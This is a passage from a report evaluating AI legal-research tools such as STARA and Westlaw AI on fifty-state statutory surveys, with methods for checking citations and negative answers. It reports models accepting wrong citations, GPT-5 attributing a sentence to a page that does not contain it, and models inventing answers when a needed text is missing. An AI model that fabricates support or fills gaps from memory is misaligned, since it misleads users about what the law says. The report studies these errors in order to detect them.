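5. **Accept or reject each remaining passage.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B in the 2025 tests, compares every candidate with the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.

An ordinary RAG model receives a few passages together and writes one response, so it can answer yes by combining several related rules. Westlaw AI did this for Alaska with rules on child support, overpayments and food-stamp collection. STARA requires each passage to pass its test separately, and it correctly found no authority in Alaska to deduct food-stamp debts. But it could miss a power that two sections create together, unless a definition or cross-reference links them.

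### What each part contributed

Surani and colleagues tested the design on federal crimes. They began with a model that received only the text and basic instructions, then added the other parts in stages. They measured precision by reading a random sample of 50 provisions that each version had accepted. They also checked whether the model had correctly extracted the prohibited conduct, the severity of the crime and the penalty.

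| Version | Precision | Recall | All details correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text | 0.58 | 0.990 | 0.28 |
| Adding rewritten criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 0.32 |
| Adding lead-ins and provisos | 0.96 | 0.984 | 0.70 |
| Adding headings, definitions and cross-references | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Even the simplest version found almost every listed crime. Surani and colleagues suggest that provisions that look like crimes are easy to find but much harder to separate from civil penalties and disciplinary measures. The full system's list of 1,983 provisions probably contained about 40 mistakes. At a precision of 0.58, a list with nearly the same crimes would have had about 3,300 entries, 1,400 of them wrong.

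Adding lead-ins and provisos produced the largest gain, raising the number of correct provisions in the sample from 38 to 48. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from rewriting the criteria, from 29 to 38, is less certain. The last step, adding headings and definitions, produced only one more correct provision, and the project page of Surani and colleagues gives the full system a precision of 0.96, which would mean no gain. This step may still have helped with the details of each crime, but even the full system got a detail wrong or omitted one in about a quarter of cases.

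Stanford HAI claims that STARA makes models "as much as three times more accurate" than a general-purpose system. That figure probably comes from the score for those details, which rose from 0.28 to 0.76. Precision rose by a factor of only 1.7. All four versions seem to have classified passages one by one, so the experiment does not show how much that step improves on a search that returns only five passages.

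Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect recall may not carry over to other subjects. STARA's recall was 0.87 on LaborBench, where states express the same rule in many ways.

### Time, cost and remaining errors

STARA is much slower than the commercial tools. Afane and colleagues report that a batch of five questions took about 20 minutes for one state. Running all fifty states in sequence would therefore take 16.7 hours, or about 3.3 hours per question. Running four tasks at once reduces the time per question to about 50 minutes.

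Surani and colleagues put the cost of their two graphics processors at $2.58 an hour, so a fifty-state question on the same hardware would cost less than $9. Their San Francisco survey took 20 minutes and cost $0.86, compared with an estimated 8 to 13.5 hours and $3,000 for a person. The human estimate looks high, since it implies a rate of at least $220 an hour, and the figure for STARA leaves out the time lawyers spend writing criteria and checking results. But the manual searches also missed bodies. In about two hours, two city employees found 21 and 30 of the 35 known bodies in one part of the code.

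Keyword filters save much of the computing, which matters for large codes. Hariri and Ho count nearly 160,000 sections in California's. For LaborBench, Afane and colleagues wrote eight filters, each covering five questions. To pass a filter, a passage had to contain both a general term, such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and a term specific to those five questions, such as "reserve ratio".

Afane and colleagues blame STARA's keyword filters for many of its 69 missed provisions, especially on coverage of nonprofit organizations. This explanation is doubtful, because the filter they print for that question accepts passages containing "nonprofit", "religious", "charitable" or "church". A statute that extends coverage to such organizations would usually include one of these words, so the model itself may have rejected some of the missing provisions. Users can run STARA without a filter, at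 a higher cost. Replacing keywords with embeddings may not be an improvement, since Surani and colleagues found that embeddings missed many of the less typical provisions.

A simple comparison of state names could catch the two wrong yes answers in which STARA cited the wrong state's law. The reasoning errors are harder to prevent, and two of them show what a passage-by-passage test can still get wrong.

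In one false positive, STARA read Michigan § 421.11, a section on sharing food-stamp information, as a power to deduct debts. The section concerns both food stamps and unemployment insurance and grants a power, but not the one in the question.

The other is Wyoming § 27-3-102. STARA quoted the clause accurately but treated the commission's power to choose another base period as an option for workers with too few wages. A criterion requiring the provision itself to give claimants that option might have prevented the mistake.

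### Quoting the operative clause

A survey tool could require the model to copy the exact words that create a rule before it answers yes. Ordinary software could then search the cited section for those words and reject the answer if they were missing. This would catch citations to sections that do not exist. Westlaw AI would also have had no text to quote for the 120-day deadline it reported in Tennessee.

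*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows why software should do the comparison. Verma took real citations to court decisions and changed some to point to a different case or to the wrong page of the right case. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the statement it was cited for. In one example, the statement quoted a court on the need to read statements "in context", but the substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence it did not contain.

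When GPT-5 accepted a wrong-page citation for a statement that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92 percent of the time. A text search that allowed for brackets, omissions and scanning errors would have found the problem in all of those cases.

Some models detect misquotations well when they search the sources themselves. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) replaced one or two words in quotations from court decisions with synonyms. A GPT-5 agent caught 95.2 percent of the changes, while weaker models caught around half of the errors involving a decision's content.

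An accurate quotation can still fail to answer the question. STARA's Wyoming answer and the current wording of Alaska's child-support rule would both pass a text search. A tool could also quote Michigan's old benefit formula without its cutoff date. Quotation helps readers find such errors faster but does not remove them.

### Testing whether the passage supports the answer

A system can separately test whether the passage entails the answer, meaning that the answer follows from the text. The checking model receives the passage and the proposed answer, ideally without the reasoning that produced the answer.

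Verma's models did this well only when the error was obvious. They caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37 to 61 percent of wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in legal briefs. When they missed an error, they often treated a shared topic as support. Verma then tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and reject passages that were merely on the same subject. The results for three of the models on court opinions show the trade-off.

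| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

The effect on a survey depends on both rates. Let P be the tool's precision before the check, d the share of wrong yes answers that the check catches, and f the share of right yes answers that it rejects. Then:

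- precision after the check = P(1 − f) / [P(1 − f) + (1 − P)(1 − d)]

Westlaw AI's precision was 0.50. A check with GPT-5.4's rates would raise it to 0.68 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the stricter one. The check would also reject some correct answers, so recall would fall from 0.91 to 0.79 and 0.73, respectively. These figures are only an illustration, since Verma did not test citations to statutes.

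Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with agents that could search for cases. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the planted errors, but only 40.8 percent of its warnings were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of its warnings were correct.

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts a legal answer and a second model checks each claim against its source without seeing the first model's reasoning. Measured against the judgments of two people with legal training on 148 claims, the checker's warnings had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88.

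Those are good scores for a list of points for a reader to examine. But Qian and colleagues also made the system rewrite any draft that fell below a high threshold on this check. It rewrote almost every answer, which lowered the share of correct and properly cited answers from 70.8 to 48.1 percent. A survey tool would do better to show the warning beside the entry, or withhold the yes, than to make the model keep rewriting its answer.

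An entailment test also works poorly for negative answers. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a draft stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause on revenue sharing. No single clause can show that the rest of a contract omits something, so the claim could be true even though the checker marked it as unsupported.

### Reporting that no provision was found

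A negative answer needs a record of the search to support it. STARA's report includes the provisions that the model rejected and the reasons, so a reader can see what it considered. A survey tool should also report "no provision found" only when it has searched the relevant law and every candidate has failed, and "cannot determine" when a definition or regulation is missing.

A model that is offered these answers may not use them when it should. Precision barely improved when Hariri and Ho gave their models a similar option.

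In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the "cannot determine" case with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law. Each question depends on two linked provisions. One question asks how to measure a building's floor area, which the fire rules leave to a separate building decree. The right choice is the decree's definition when both texts are present, and "Cannot be answered with the given information" when the decree is missing.

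Models with extra training in the field were more likely to invent an answer when the second text was missing. Legal publishers that train models on their own material could face the same problem, because training on a subject may make a model more likely to fill gaps from memory.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as proof that something does not exist. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and more often looked elsewhere or left the question open.

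Even STARA's negative answers need some checking. On LaborBench, roughly 8 percent of them (69 of about 890) missed a provision that exists. A user cannot tell from the answer alone whether the state has no such rule or the filter removed it, so a "no provision found" result should list the chapters searched and the search terms used.

### Control questions

A user can also test a tool by including questions whose answer is known to be no. Two examples are whether Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts and whether Tennessee allows voluntary contributions, as long as someone has confirmed that the law has not changed. If the tool answers yes to several of these questions, its other yes answers deserve little trust.

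No study appears to have tested this method on a survey tool, but the 2026 results suggest it would work well. Westlaw AI answered yes to every question about excluded workers, including seven that in effect served as controls because the correct answer was no.

A few controls are enough to expose a strong tendency to answer yes. If a tool wrongly answers yes 60 percent of the time, as Westlaw AI did on the lower estimate, it has about a 1 percent chance of getting all five controls right (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). A tool with a 10 percent error rate would get all five right 59 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a tool tends to repeat a mistake across states, so the controls should cover several questions.

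The controls also have to be difficult enough. Verma's models rejected nearly every citation to an unrelated case but missed many wrong pages from the right case. Similarly, almost any tool would look careful if asked about an absurd rule. Alaska is a good control for food-stamp debts because it has a similar rule on child support.

A tool that usually answers no will pass these controls even if it is a poor tool. Lexis+ AI had no false positives on food-stamp debts or voluntary contributions, yet it missed most of the states that have those rules. The controls should therefore include some states where the rule certainly exists, such as Alabama for food-stamp debts.

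### Results from newer models

No one seems to have published LaborBench scores for the leading models of 2026, which may be much better than the older models that have been tested at telling a related provision from an operative clause.

The closest recent test is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI, 2026), which gave 413 questions written by lawyers to 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models worked as agents that could search the web and court decisions. More than two thirds of the questions involved interpreting statutes, but they were not fifty-state surveys.

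Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its answers fully correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40 percent. An answer failed if it missed any of about nine required points or contained an invalid citation. When partly correct answers counted, Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the available credit. A single yes-or-no entry in a survey is a much smaller task, so the 42.9 percent figure does not estimate such a model's accuracy on LaborBench.

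Access to sources made a great difference. Without search tools, Opus 4.8 got only 8.7 percent of the questions fully right. But more searching did not reliably improve the answers. Opus 4.8 averaged about 12 rounds of work per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged almost 100 and got 15.5 percent fully right. Drozdov and colleagues observed that the stronger agents spent their effort reading and verifying the law instead of repeating searches.

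In 4.3 percent of all runs, the answer met every legal requirement but failed because a link was invalid or led to something other than the cited authority. A survey scored only on yes or no would have counted those answers as correct.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, likewise separates finding statutes from applying them. Even the best agents found the right sections for only some of the questions. When the researchers supplied those sections, the models still differed widely in how well they applied the law to the facts, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matched the best models.
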